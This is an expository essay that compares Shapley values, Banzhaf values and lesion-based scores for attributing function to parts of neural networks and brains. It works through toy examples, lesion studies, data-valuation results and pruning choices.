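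The Shapley value avoids both mistakes in many cases because it measures each component's effect with and without its backups and partners. In the invented network with components A to D, A scores 1, although its single-lesion and leave-one-in effects are both 0. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to yeast genes and the neurons of a worm. They treated the Shapley value as "the unique fair measure of each element's contribution". If that is right, we don't need to choose a rule for each purpose.

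### What the axioms require

"Unique" refers to a theorem. As Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, restate it, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all components add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the intact network and the network with everything knocked out.
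- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every set of the others get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never makes any difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if the score function is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

The last three are hard to object to. Additivity, for example, means that a component's score on a test of 1,000 questions is the sum of its scores on the individual questions.

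Single-lesion effects, leave-one-in effects and Banzhaf values also satisfy these three axioms. All four rules are weighted averages of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on how many other components are working. If a component's marginal contributions are all zero, so is any average of them. Interchangeable components have the same averages, and adding two score functions adds the averages. Of the axioms, only efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from the other three rules. In the invented network the total to divide is 7, but the Banzhaf values add up to 8.5 and the leave-one-in effects to 1. The single-lesion effects do add up to 7, but only by coincidence.

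It takes only a few lines to see why efficiency leaves a single rule standing. Let wₖ be the weight a rule gives to states with k other components working, and let pₖ be the share of that weight that falls on each particular set of k components. Now add up the scores of all n components. Take any set T of t components that is neither empty nor full. The number v(T) enters the sum with a plus sign once for each of the t members of T, as the state reached when that member comes on, and each time its weight is pₜ₋₁. It enters with a minus sign once for each of the n − t components outside T, as the state before that component comes on, with weight pₜ. The total can equal v(N) − v(∅) for every possible v only if these terms cancel:

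t · pₜ₋₁ = (n − t) · pₜ.

Writing p in terms of w gives wₜ₋₁ = wₜ. All n weights therefore equal 1/n, and the resulting score is the Shapley value.

The Shapley value gives every set size equal weight because its scores must add up to the total being divided. This weighting does not depend on which damaged states occur in practice or which ones a researcher cares about.

### Estimating it from random orders

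Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the scores of all 2ⁿ sets. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* says the earliest versions of the method required all of these scores, or at least approximations of them. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five yeast genes and trained a predictor to supply the other 11.

For larger networks, researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling. They switch the components on one at a time in a random order and record how much each one changes the score, which gives one marginal contribution per component. Averaging these contributions over many orders gives an estimate that is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

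Averaging over only two orders gives poor estimates for the invented network. In the order D, B, C, A, the components add 1, 0, 6 and 0. In the order C, A, B, D, they add 0, 6, 0 and 1. The averages are 3 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D, while the true values are 1, 1, 4 and 1. The estimates still add up to 7 because the contributions in any single order do, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate. After 1,000 orders, the typical error in A's score would be about 0.07, and halving it would take 4,000 orders.

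For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, sampling 1,000 orders takes about 143,000 runs of the test, compared with 145 for single lesions. Whether 1,000 orders are enough depends on the network. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports that 1,000 and 10,000 orders gave results with a correlation of 1 in a simulated brain. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) put the practical limit for sampling orders at about 100 components.

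With the same number of runs, a newer estimator from Liu and colleagues gave more accurate scores than existing methods. It first fits a simple approximation of v whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. It then uses further samples only to correct for the difference between the approximation and the real scores, and chooses which sets to test so that the remaining error is small. The technique also works for Banzhaf values and other weightings, so the amount of computation alone gives little reason to prefer one average over another.

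### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) make the most detailed argument against single lesions. They evolved a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human. The network was a weak player, but it was small enough to analyze completely.

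Fakhar and Hilgetag knocked out every neuron and every connection individually. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which produced about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Because scores in the game vary a lot, they had the network play 8,192 games for each single lesion and 16 for each combination. The Shapley analysis therefore took about 1.1 million games and the single lesions almost 600,000, even though the Shapley analysis tested far more lesions.

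Both methods showed that most parts contribute little, but they gave different results for the important ones. In the single lesions, the most important neurons were two of the inputs, and the most damaging connection to remove was a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost no harm. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. It also gave a large negative value to the connection to neuron 0 from an input labeled −4, a connection that had seemed unimportant in the single lesions.

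Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this to neuron 0, which stands for the move "do nothing". Input −4 excites neuron 0, and the loop suppresses it. If only the loop is removed, neuron 0 wins the competition between moves and the player freezes. Once the input is gone, there is nothing to suppress, so removing the loop as well does no further harm.

We can reduce this to a two-component game in which the score is 1 if the player moves and 0 if it freezes.

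| Working | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| loop only | 1 |
| input only | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The single-lesion effect is 1 for the loop and 0 for the input. The Shapley values are ½ and −½.

Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion results biased. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs on average from the quantity it is meant to estimate. A single-lesion effect is meant to measure what happens when one part of the intact network fails, and here it does so correctly for the loop, the input and neuron 0. It is biased only as an estimate of the Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that the parts with large single-lesion effects were the ones whose loss most disturbed the coordination among the other neurons, and that the Shapley values did not show this pattern. They took this as misleading support for the wrong ranking. The agreement is weak evidence either way, since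 they measured both quantities in the same singly lesioned networks, but the only basis for calling the ranking wrong is that it disagrees with the Shapley values.

Their complaint is partly right, because single lesions alone don't show that the input is the reason the loop matters. The Shapley values usefully drew attention to the input, but they did not reveal its relationship to the loop. To find that, Fakhar and Hilgetag used a separate measure, introduced by Keinan and colleagues, which compares the value of a pair with the value of each member when the other is off. In the two-component game, the pair is worth 0, the loop without the input is worth 0, and the input without the loop is worth −1. The interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1, the strong synergy that they also found in the real network. A plain double lesion would also have revealed this synergy.

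The mechanism also doesn't explain why neuron 0 ranked first. Knocking out the whole neuron removes the loop and the input's connection at once, which is harmless by this account. The high value must come from something else that happens in heavily lesioned versions of the network, so the neuron's rank does not describe its role in the intact network that plays the game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's practical advice is milder than the word "biased" suggests. They recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses more than to map functions. They also warn that a Shapley value doesn't show what a part computes.

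### Tests with a known answer

A fairer test of bias uses a system where the right answer is known in advance. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) built such systems from the brain scans of 581 stroke patients. They divided the brain into 41 areas, made one or two responsible for an imaginary ability, and calculated how well each patient would perform given their real damage. They then tested how well several methods could identify the responsible areas from the damage and the performance.

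One method took one area at a time and compared patients with and without damage to it. Another, Multi-Area Pattern Prediction (MAPP), trained a program to predict performance from the damage to all areas and measured how much worse the prediction became without information about a given area. The Shapley analysis also trained such a program, used it to predict performance for the combinations of damage that no patient had, and estimated Shapley values from the results.

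The table shows the percentage of areas that each method classified correctly when damage was all-or-nothing. The last two columns follow from the definitions of the imaginary abilities. They show what a researcher would find with clean single lesions and exact Shapley values if they could knock out areas at will.

| Areas responsible | Comparing patients | MAPP | Shapley analysis | Clean single lesions | Exact Shapley values |
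|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 48 | 100 | 100 | find it | find it |
| two, both needed | 35 | 100 | 100 | find both | find both |
| two, either is enough | 47 | 98 | 93 | miss both | find both |
| two, performance normal if both work or both fail | 47 | 95 | 95 | find both | miss both |

The Shapley analysis easily beats the patient comparison. But the comparison fails even when a single area performs the whole function, a case that any clean lesion experiment would get right. It fails because strokes follow blood vessels and so tend to damage neighboring areas together, which can make an area seem responsible for a deficit that damage to its neighbor caused. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, had traced mislocated functions to these correlated patterns of damage. Knocking out one attention head at a time avoids this problem.

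MAPP did about as well as the Shapley analysis without using Shapley values. It even resembles a single lesion, since it removes one area at a time from the predictor's information. The successful methods all consider the areas jointly, which makes it possible to separate an area from its neighbors.

Single lesions and Shapley values each fail once in these four tests. In the third row, single lesions miss both of two redundant areas, which supports the main complaint against them. In the fourth row, both areas have a Shapley value of zero, because switching one on helps if the other is working and hurts just as much if it isn't. Efficiency and symmetry require this result, since performance is the same with both areas on as with both off, which leaves a total of 0 to divide equally between them. The Shapley analysis still identified the responsible areas in 96% of cases, but that success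 must come from the way it estimated the values, since the exact values are zero.

Both successful methods also did worse when performance declined gradually with damage. With two areas that were both needed, accuracy fell to 53% for MAPP and 59% for the Shapley analysis. Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, add that the near-perfect scores are partly due to the simplicity of the imaginary abilities. They tried a different method that also considers all areas jointly but favors explanations with few areas. When a single area caused a simulated deficit, the method found it almost every time. But for two real deficits in 180 stroke patients, the areas it identified changed drastically from one random subsample of patients to the next.

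### Image generators and a language model

To serve as a general score, Shapley values must also be practical to compute for networks that people use. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, by Shrey Dixit, Fakhar, Hilgetag and three others, extends the analysis to the filters of an image generator and to Mixtral, a language model. Each layer of Mixtral contains eight alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and passes each piece of text to two of them. The analysis treats each of the 256 experts as one component. At 1,000 orders, that means roughly 256,000 runs. The method can therefore handle more than 100 components, but it helps that each expert is a large part of the network, because Mixtral has far too many neurons to score individually.

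The findings include experts in Mixtral that contribute mainly to particular languages. For the image generator, the analysis treats the brightness of each pixel as a separate score function and calculates a filter's Shapley value for each one. This produces a map for each filter instead of a single number.

Because Shapley values satisfy efficiency, the maps of all the filters add up to the difference between the normal picture and the one the generator produces with every filter off. This makes them useful for splitting a picture into parts with nothing missing or counted twice. None of the other three rules guarantees this. A filter's map still doesn't show what would vanish from the picture if someone deleted that filter, because it averages the filter's effect over generators with many different sets of other filters off.

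### Who needs a division?

Efficiency matters when there is a fixed total to divide. Fakhar and Hilgetag explain the Shapley value using the example of colleagues who share an office and have to split the energy bill. Their shares must add up to the bill exactly, and nobody should pay for electricity they didn't use. Researchers who rank the nodes of social networks have long treated dividing a total as a special purpose. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) points out that efficiency can be dropped if the aim is to measure the players' power rather than divide a payoff.

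None of the three practical requests is for a division of credit. Someone pruning a network wants the best set of a given size. In the invented network, the best pair to keep is C with either A or B, which scores 6. The Shapley values are 4 for C and 1 for each of the others, so they don't distinguish that pair from C and D, which scores 1. Someone removing a behavior wants a small set whose loss eliminates it, whether or not the credit was split fairly. Someone predicting a joint knockout does want numbers that add up, but efficiency guarantees the right sum only when every component is switched off at once.

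Early users of the method seem to have noticed this last limit. Besides computing Shapley values for their yeast genes, Kaufman and colleagues built a formula to predict how well the yeast would repair its DNA with any combination of those genes missing. In the formula, the gene *RAD18* multiplies every other term, so the other genes have no effect without it, which a list of five shares cannot express. The formula also omits *CTF18*, a gene with a 4% share of the credit but no major role in any combination.

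*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the simplest form of the same difficulty, with two identical models that can each do a job alone. Each gets a Shapley value of ½. Removing one has no effect on performance and removing both lowers it by 1, so ½ isn't the effect of any removal, though it is a sensible way to split a fee between them.

Without efficiency, there is no unique rule, so researchers could pick whichever weights gave the ranking they liked. They can guard against this by deriving the weights from the planned use and fixing them before they see the scores. Requiring efficiency produces a unique rule, but uniqueness doesn't make the rule suitable if efficiency has nothing to do with the question.

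A better defense treats the Shapley value as a forecast rather than a fair division of a total. Suppose a network will suffer damage of unknown extent, every number of surviving components is equally likely, and chance alone decides which ones survive. A component's Shapley value is then exactly the average difference it will make. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) gives this interpretation. Averaging a component's effect over all retention rates from 0 to 1 gives the same value.

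The assumptions are demanding, though. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they imply a probability of about 90% that at least 15 of the other heads are disabled, and of less than 1% that all the others work. Few people run a language model with that many heads disabled. People who prune a model, cut out a behavior or plan a particular joint knockout know roughly how much they will remove, and they choose what to remove instead of leaving it to chance. The extent of a stroke is unknown beforehand, but even strokes don't damage brain areas at random.

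Not knowing the extent of the damage also doesn't determine the weights, because we could just as naturally treat every set of survivors as equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value.

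## The Banzhaf value and scores fitted to a chosen knockout rate

In a 1965 law review article on weighted voting, John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by the share of all groups of other voters that would lose without this voter and win with them. The Banzhaf value extends this idea to any score, so it can also apply to the components of a network. It gives every set of components equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. The Banzhaf weighting may look just as arbitrary as the Shapley weighting. The best argument for it comes from Hammer and Holzman (1992), who showed in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* that Banzhaf values are the coefficients you get when you fit a linear function to v. This argument doesn't depend on voting or fairness.

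### The best straight line

Suppose we want to replace the 2ⁿ values of v with a simple formula, a constant plus a fixed amount for each working component. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i works and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is

ℓ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ.

If the components interact, no formula of this kind fits every value exactly. The usual compromise is to choose the constant b₀ and the slopes b₁ to bₙ that minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ sets. The slopes are then the Banzhaf values. The theorem holds for any real-valued v, even if adding a component sometimes lowers v.

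To see why, let each component work with probability ½, independently of the others, so that every set is equally likely. Rewrite the formula as c + Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − ½), where the sum runs over all components. Each term xᵢ − ½ is zero on average, and because the components are independent, no two of these terms are correlated. The best value of one coefficient therefore doesn't depend on the others, and we can fit each one separately. The constant c is the average of v over all sets. The slope is

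bᵢ = covariance of v and xᵢ ÷ variance of xᵢ = (average of v with i on) − (average of v with i off).

The on/off states of the other components have the same distribution whether i is on or off, so this difference is the average marginal contribution of i over all sets of the others, which is the Banzhaf value. Multiplying out the formula gives the intercept, b₀ = (average of v) − ½ × (sum of the slopes).

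In the invented network with components A to D, v averages 2.75 and the Banzhaf values add up to 8.5, so the intercept is 2.75 − 4.25 = −1.5. The best line is

−1.5 + 1.5x_A + 1.5x_B + 4.5x_C + x_D.

The line correctly predicts 7 for the intact network. Its error is largest when C is on and A and B are off. If D is also off, the line predicts 3, but the true score is 0. Over all 16 sets, the line accounts for 74% of the variance in v.

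### The Shapley value as a different fit

The Shapley value also solves a regression problem, as Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988) showed in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*. There are two changes. The line has to match v exactly when everything is off and when everything is on, and the squared errors for the remaining sets no longer count equally. A set with s working components gets the weight

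1 / C(n − 2, s − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

With four components, a set with one or three working components counts twice as much as a set with two. The difference grows with the number of components. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the 144 sets with a single working head together carry 36 times as much weight as the roughly 10⁴² sets with 72 working heads. The Shapley line therefore fits networks best when nearly all or nearly none of their components work, and fits those in between less well.

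In the invented network, the Shapley line is x_A + x_B + 4x_C + x_D. It is exact for the full network and the empty one, whereas the Banzhaf line predicts −1.5 instead of 0 for the empty network. But the Shapley line's average squared error over the 16 sets is 3, compared with 2.25 for the Banzhaf line.

### From one half to any retention rate

Few people who knock out components want to disable half the network. The regression argument works just as well if each component is on with some other probability p, the retention rate. The terms become xᵢ − p, and the slope is again the average marginal contribution of i, now over sets of the others drawn at that rate:

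bᵢ(p) = Σ p^|T| (1 − p)^(n−1−|T|) [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The sum runs over all sets T of the other components, and |T| is the number of components in T. The intercept is the average of v at that rate minus p times the sum of the slopes. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) developed this family of scores, the weighted Banzhaf values, in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*.

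In the invented network, A adds 6 when C works and B doesn't, which happens with probability p(1 − p). A and B therefore each score 6p(1 − p). C adds 6 unless A and B are both off, so it scores 6[1 − (1 − p)²] = 6p(2 − p). D scores 1 for every p.

| Retention rate p | A and B | C | D | Intercept | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 1 | −0.11 | 34% |
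| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 5.94 | 1 | −0.97 | 93% |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

As p approaches 1, the other components almost always work, and the scores become single-lesion effects. As p approaches 0, they become leave-one-in effects. At p = ½ they are Banzhaf values. Averaging A's score, 6p(1 − p), over all p from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value of 1, and averaging C's score, 6p(2 − p), gives its Shapley value of 4. The four rules therefore differ only in the retention rates they use.

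The last column of the table comes from another of Marichal and Mathonet's results. The line explains a share of the variance equal to p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared slopes, divided by the variance of v at that rate. A researcher can use this share to see how much the scores leave out. At p = 0.9 the four scores and the intercept describe the network well. At p = 0.1 they miss about two thirds of the variation, because most of it comes from the rare states in which C and one of its suppliers both work.

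The ranking also depends on p. D outranks A when p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79, and A outranks D in between. Below about 0.09, D outranks even C. To see when such swaps can occur, take two components i and j and a set T that contains neither. The difference between their scores is the average, at rate p, of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}).

This compares having i with having j when everything else is the same. If i is at least as good as j alongside every set T, j never ranks above i, whatever the value of p. C is at least as good as A alongside every such set, so it never ranks below A. Having A instead of D is better by 5 when C works without B and worse by 1 otherwise, so the order of A and D depends on how often C works without B.

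Components can also have separate retention rates. A's score is then 6 × (C's rate) × (1 − B's rate). If C is always kept and B is kept half the time, A's score is 3. A's own rate doesn't enter the formula, since the score compares A on with A off.

The Shapley value averages a component's score over all values of one knockout rate shared by every component, so it suits damage of unknown overall severity. The Banzhaf value suits components whose reliabilities are unknown and unrelated. Marichal and Mathonet show that it equals the average score when each component has its own knockout rate, independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

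### Estimating the scores

We can estimate the slope by running the test on many random sets, switching each component on with probability p. A component's score is the average result of the runs in which it was on minus the average result of the runs in which it was off. Wang and Jia (2022) introduced this estimator for p = ½ in *Data Banzhaf*, and Li and Yu (2023) extended it to other rates in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*. Every run helps to estimate every component's score, whereas a run in the random-order method for Shapley values helps to estimate at most two, those of the component just switched on and the one switched on next.

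But each average also picks up the variation caused by all the other components, which can be much larger than the effect of the one being scored. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by fitting all the slopes at once to the sampled sets. It also pairs each set with its complement, the set of components left out. Each component is then on in exactly half the runs, so the constant part of v cancels out of the slopes.

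The method was tested on scores for input features, mostly in models made of decision trees, where the exact Banzhaf values could be calculated. On crime data with 101 features and about 2,000 runs, its median relative error (squared error divided by the squared size of the true values) was 0.0008. Sampling marginal contributions for one feature at a time gave 0.0123, and Wang and Jia's estimator gave 0.0547. At the same 20 runs per component, 144 attention heads would take 2,880 runs, but the accuracy might be different.

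Hammer and Holzman's general theorem shows that their regression recovers Banzhaf values even when v takes values other than 0 and 1 or falls as components are added. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues say the regression doesn't work in those cases, but that restriction applies only to Hammer and Holzman's corollary about voting power. *Kernel Banzhaf* contributes the fast estimator and its error guarantees.

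### Rankings when the scores are noisy

The other main argument for the Banzhaf value is that its rankings stay stable when measurements of v are noisy. Most of the evidence comes from valuing training examples, where S is a set of examples and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on them. Training involves chance, so repeating it on the same examples gives a different accuracy.

Wang and Jia measured the consequences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. They computed the values of training images in five runs that differed only in their random seeds, then compared the rankings. The rankings from leave-one-out, the equivalent of a single lesion, and from Shapley values were close to random, with average rank correlations between runs of 0.001 and 0.038. The average correlation for Banzhaf values was 0.856.

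They explain the result with a quantity they call the safety margin. For two examples whose average difference in usefulness is at least τ at every set size, the safety margin is the smallest total error in v that could reverse their order. Total error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2ⁿ sets. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all rules that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency.

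| Rule | Safety margin | With 4 examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)), summed over k from 1 to n − 1 | 1.9τ | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 2τ | 512τ |

Intuitively, errors do the most damage in the sets with the most weight. Leave-one-out relies on two values of v, so errors in those two alone can reverse a ranking. The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, so it doesn't depend as heavily on any few of them.

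The huge margin for large n assumes that someone has evaluated v on all 2ⁿ sets, which lets the errors average out. Nobody can do this for 144 attention heads. With a sample of runs, the noise in a Banzhaf score shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The guarantee also covers the worst possible errors, which may differ greatly from the errors in a real experiment.

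Li and Yu tested the claim against other retention rates on 20 datasets and found that one half was the most stable rate for only one. The most stable rate was below one half for 16 datasets and above it for three, and it ranged from 0 to 0.85. On a gas-sensor dataset, the rank correlation between runs was 0.959 at p = 0.05 and 0.729 at p = ½. The ordinary Banzhaf value still beat the Shapley value on all 20 datasets. Part of that advantage may come from the estimators, since Li and Yu estimated Banzhaf values with the method that reuses every run and Shapley values with random orders.

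They also derived the best rate for a simple kind of noise. Suppose the error in v(S) is a product of random factors, one per example, and each factor depends on whether that example is in S. Let α be the variance of the factor when the example is out, β its variance when the example is in, and γ the covariance between the two. If γ is smaller than both variances, the most robust rate is

p = (α − γ)/(α + β − 2γ).

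If α = β, this is ½. If α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, it is 0.75, because smaller sets are noisier and the score should rely more on larger ones.

A ranking can be stable without being useful; an alphabetical ranking, for example, would never change. Li and Yu also flipped the labels of 20% of the training examples and checked whether low scores identified them. On one artificial dataset, scores were most stable at a rate of 0.80 but detected wrong labels best at 0.05. The Shapley value found more wrong labels on that dataset than the ordinary Banzhaf value did. In Wang and Jia's own results, the Banzhaf value was ahead on most of the 13 datasets but clearly behind the Shapley value on several.

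*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) also supports the Banzhaf value for training data. It examines how rankings of the data change when the researcher switches to a different performance measure. Banzhaf rankings changed least on nearly every dataset. On the Titanic passenger dataset, the measures agreed most about medium-sized sets, which get most of the Banzhaf value's weight.

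*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that adding meaningless training examples left the Banzhaf values of the original examples unchanged, while their Shapley values fell by more than 25% in total. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new case from the most similar training examples, so a distant, meaningless example can influence it only when hardly any closer ones are present. The Shapley value gives far more weight to such nearly empty sets than the Banzhaf value does.

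Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* that Shapley and Banzhaf values usually ranked input features almost identically. On three datasets, an average of one swap among the top ten features turned one ranking into the other. Rounding errors affected Shapley values much more than Banzhaf values, and they dominated the results in an artificial example with trees about 50 levels deep. But these errors come from the exact algorithms for decision trees, so they are weak evidence about sampled scores for a neural network. The noise tests in *Kernel Banzhaf* don't show which rule is less sensitive to noise either, because they compare only ways of estimating Banzhaf values.

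None of this research scores the components of a network, where the noise is different. The network isn't retrained between runs, and it normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input with the same components knocked out. Some randomness remains if the researcher draws new test questions or resamples the replacement values, or if the task itself involves chance, as in the Space Invaders experiment. One attention head can also matter far more than one photograph among thousands, so single-lesion rankings of heads may be much more stable than Wang and Jia's leave-one-out rankings.

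### Scores that don't add up

Banzhaf values don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), which makes them unsuitable for dividing a fixed total. But the slopes of a fitted line needn't add up to that total, because the line also has an intercept. Wang and Jia add that many uses need only a ranking, which stays the same if we multiply all the scores by a positive constant. Karczmarz and colleagues object that making the scores add up requires weights based on the number of possible orders of the features, even though "man, 40" and "40, man" describe the same person.

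Forcing the Banzhaf line to match v at both extremes can also give a nonzero score to a component that does nothing. Hammer and Holzman show that the best such line under equal weights changes every slope by the same amount. If the invented network had a fifth component that never did anything, the change would be (7 − 8.5)/5 = −0.3 for each component. The fifth component would then score −0.3, and D would score 0.7 although it adds 1 in every state.

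Banzhaf values do add up in a more limited sense, called 2-efficiency, which Karczmarz and colleagues mention. If we merge two components, so that they always go on and off together, the merged component's score equals the sum of the two original scores. Merging A and B gives a component that adds 6 whenever C works, or 3 on average, which equals the sum of their separate Banzhaf values, 1.5 + 1.5. The Shapley value of the merged component is also 3, but the separate Shapley values add up to only 2.

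This helps when it is unclear whether two neurons should count as one component or two, but it doesn't extend to larger groups. Treating A, B and C as one component gives a score of 6, while their separate Banzhaf values add up to 7.5. It also fails at other retention rates. At p = 1, A and B each score 0, but the merged component scores 6.

### Choosing p

A researcher using a score that depends on p must also choose p, and in the invented network that choice decides whether A or D ranks higher. The other rules don't avoid the choice, because each of them fixes p or averages over it. Li and Yu restate a more general theorem that every rule satisfying a short list of basic axioms is an average of weighted Banzhaf values over some distribution of p. One of these axioms requires that adding an item that never makes a difference leaves the other scores unchanged. Choosing p explicitly lets other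 people see the assumption and question it.

The planned use is often a guide to choosing p. Someone who expects to lose about 14 of 144 heads at random can set p to 0.9. The number of working heads will then average about 130, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If the extent of the damage is uncertain, it makes sense to calculate the scores at several plausible rates and check whether the ranking changes. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues, who tune the rate for pruning, choose the one at which random knockouts make the network's output most variable.

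Even when the knockout rate is well chosen, the knockouts may not be random. Deliberately removing the ten heads that matter least, for example, leaves a network that is not typical of those used to fit the scores. The slopes are best on average over independent failures, but they can be badly wrong for one particular set of knockouts. Methods such as COAR, which fits regressions to randomly damaged networks to predict joint knockouts, depend on the same averaging.

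### When half the network is missing

The most serious objection to the ordinary Banzhaf value is that it can be close to zero for a component the intact network depends on. This happens in deep networks that perform at chance with nearly any half of their components off, because switching one component back on then almost never changes performance.

Suppose a network scores 1 if all of ten components work and 0 otherwise. A component makes a difference only when the other nine are all on. Its Banzhaf value is therefore (½)⁹, or about 0.002, while its single-lesion effect is 1 and its Shapley value is 0.1. The ten Banzhaf values are equal, as they should be, but sampling error could easily make their estimates differ or hide them.

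Whether this happens depends on the components and on what replaces their outputs. In Oskin's experiments on single predictions, keeping only the components that carried a prediction and replacing all the others usually destroyed it, which counts against scores that rely on nearly empty networks. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues expect trained networks to be redundant enough to withstand losing many random neurons. Dropout trains networks with random neurons switched off, which prepares them for missing parts. A network is also more likely to tolerate losing half the neurons in one layer than losing half its layers.

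The Shapley value keeps some weight on nearly intact networks, which is why it gives 0.1 in the example with ten components. But about half its weight falls on states in which fewer than half of the other components work, and if the network performs at chance in all of those states, they contribute little besides noise.

A higher retention rate is a better remedy. At p = 0.95, each of the ten components scores 0.95⁹, or 0.63. Before choosing a rate, a researcher can run a few dozen random sets and check that the results vary and are mostly above chance. If they aren't mostly above chance, the rate is too low for the scores to be very informative.

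As p rises, each component is off less often, so estimating its score takes more runs. Switching off each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads about 100 times takes 200 runs at p = ½, 1,000 at p = 0.9 and 10,000 at p = 0.99. Close to p = 1, lesioning each head separately takes only 145 runs and gives nearly the same scores, unless rare joint failures have very large effects.

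## Which components to prune

Someone pruning a network chooses which components to remove rather than removing them at random, and wants the set of k components whose joint removal hurts performance least. Most people score each component once and delete the k with the lowest scores. This shortcut works only if the k lowest-scoring components are also that set.

### Deleting one, two or three of four components

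The invented network is small enough that we can try every deletion. It scores 6 if C and at least one of A and B work, plus 1 if D works, so the full network scores 7. If one component has to go, it should be A or B, because removing either one leaves the score at 7. The best pair to remove is D with either A or B, which lowers the score to 6. If three have to go, D should stay, because it scores 1 alone and each of the others scores 0.

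The table compares these losses with what each method produces. Where scores tie, it gives both possible outcomes.

| Method | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Single-lesion effect | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 0 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0 or 1 | 1 or 6 | 7 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Single lesions, rescored after each deletion | 0 | 1 | 7 |
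| Building up from nothing, rescored after each addition | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Single lesions identify the right component to prune when only one will be deleted, because each single-lesion effect is exactly the loss from deleting that component. They fail when two will be deleted, because A and B both score 0, so pruning by this ranking removes both and leaves C with no input signal.

Banzhaf values lead to the opposite mistake. D has the lowest score, so it is deleted first, which lowers performance by 1, although deleting A would not have lowered it at all. The next deletion is A or B, and either one happens to complete the best pair to delete. Shapley values leave A, B and D tied at 1, so the outcome depends on how the tie is broken.

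When three components are removed, only pruning by the leave-one-in effect keeps D. This effect is the right score for choosing a single component to keep in any network, because it measures how well each component does alone. It is nearly useless here for removing fewer components, since it gives C the same score as A.

No other score could have succeeded at all three sizes, because the best pair to delete includes D and the best three do not. A ranking that places D among the first two deletions also includes it in the first three.

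Rescoring after each deletion partly helps. Once A is deleted, B's single-lesion effect rises from 0 to 6, so D is deleted next, and A and D are the right pair to remove. But the third deletion must be B or C, and deleting either one reduces the score to 0.

The reverse procedure starts with everything off and keeps adding the component that raises the score most. It picks D first, which is the right single survivor. None of A, B and C adds anything to D alone, so whichever it picks second, the pair scores 1 instead of 6. With three survivors it recovers, because C and one of its suppliers are both present.

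### Matching the retention rate to the cut

Choosing a retention rate p to match the planned size gives the right result only when deleting two of the four components. For one deletion, p = 0.75, so A scores 6 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.125 and D scores 1. D is therefore still deleted first, which lowers performance by 1. For three deletions, p = 0.25 gives C the highest score, 2.625, so the ranking keeps C instead of D.

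Pruning picks one set of components, while the scores average over random sets. At p = 0.75, B is missing a quarter of the time, so A's score includes its value as a backup for B. If only A is pruned, B is always present and that backup isn't needed.

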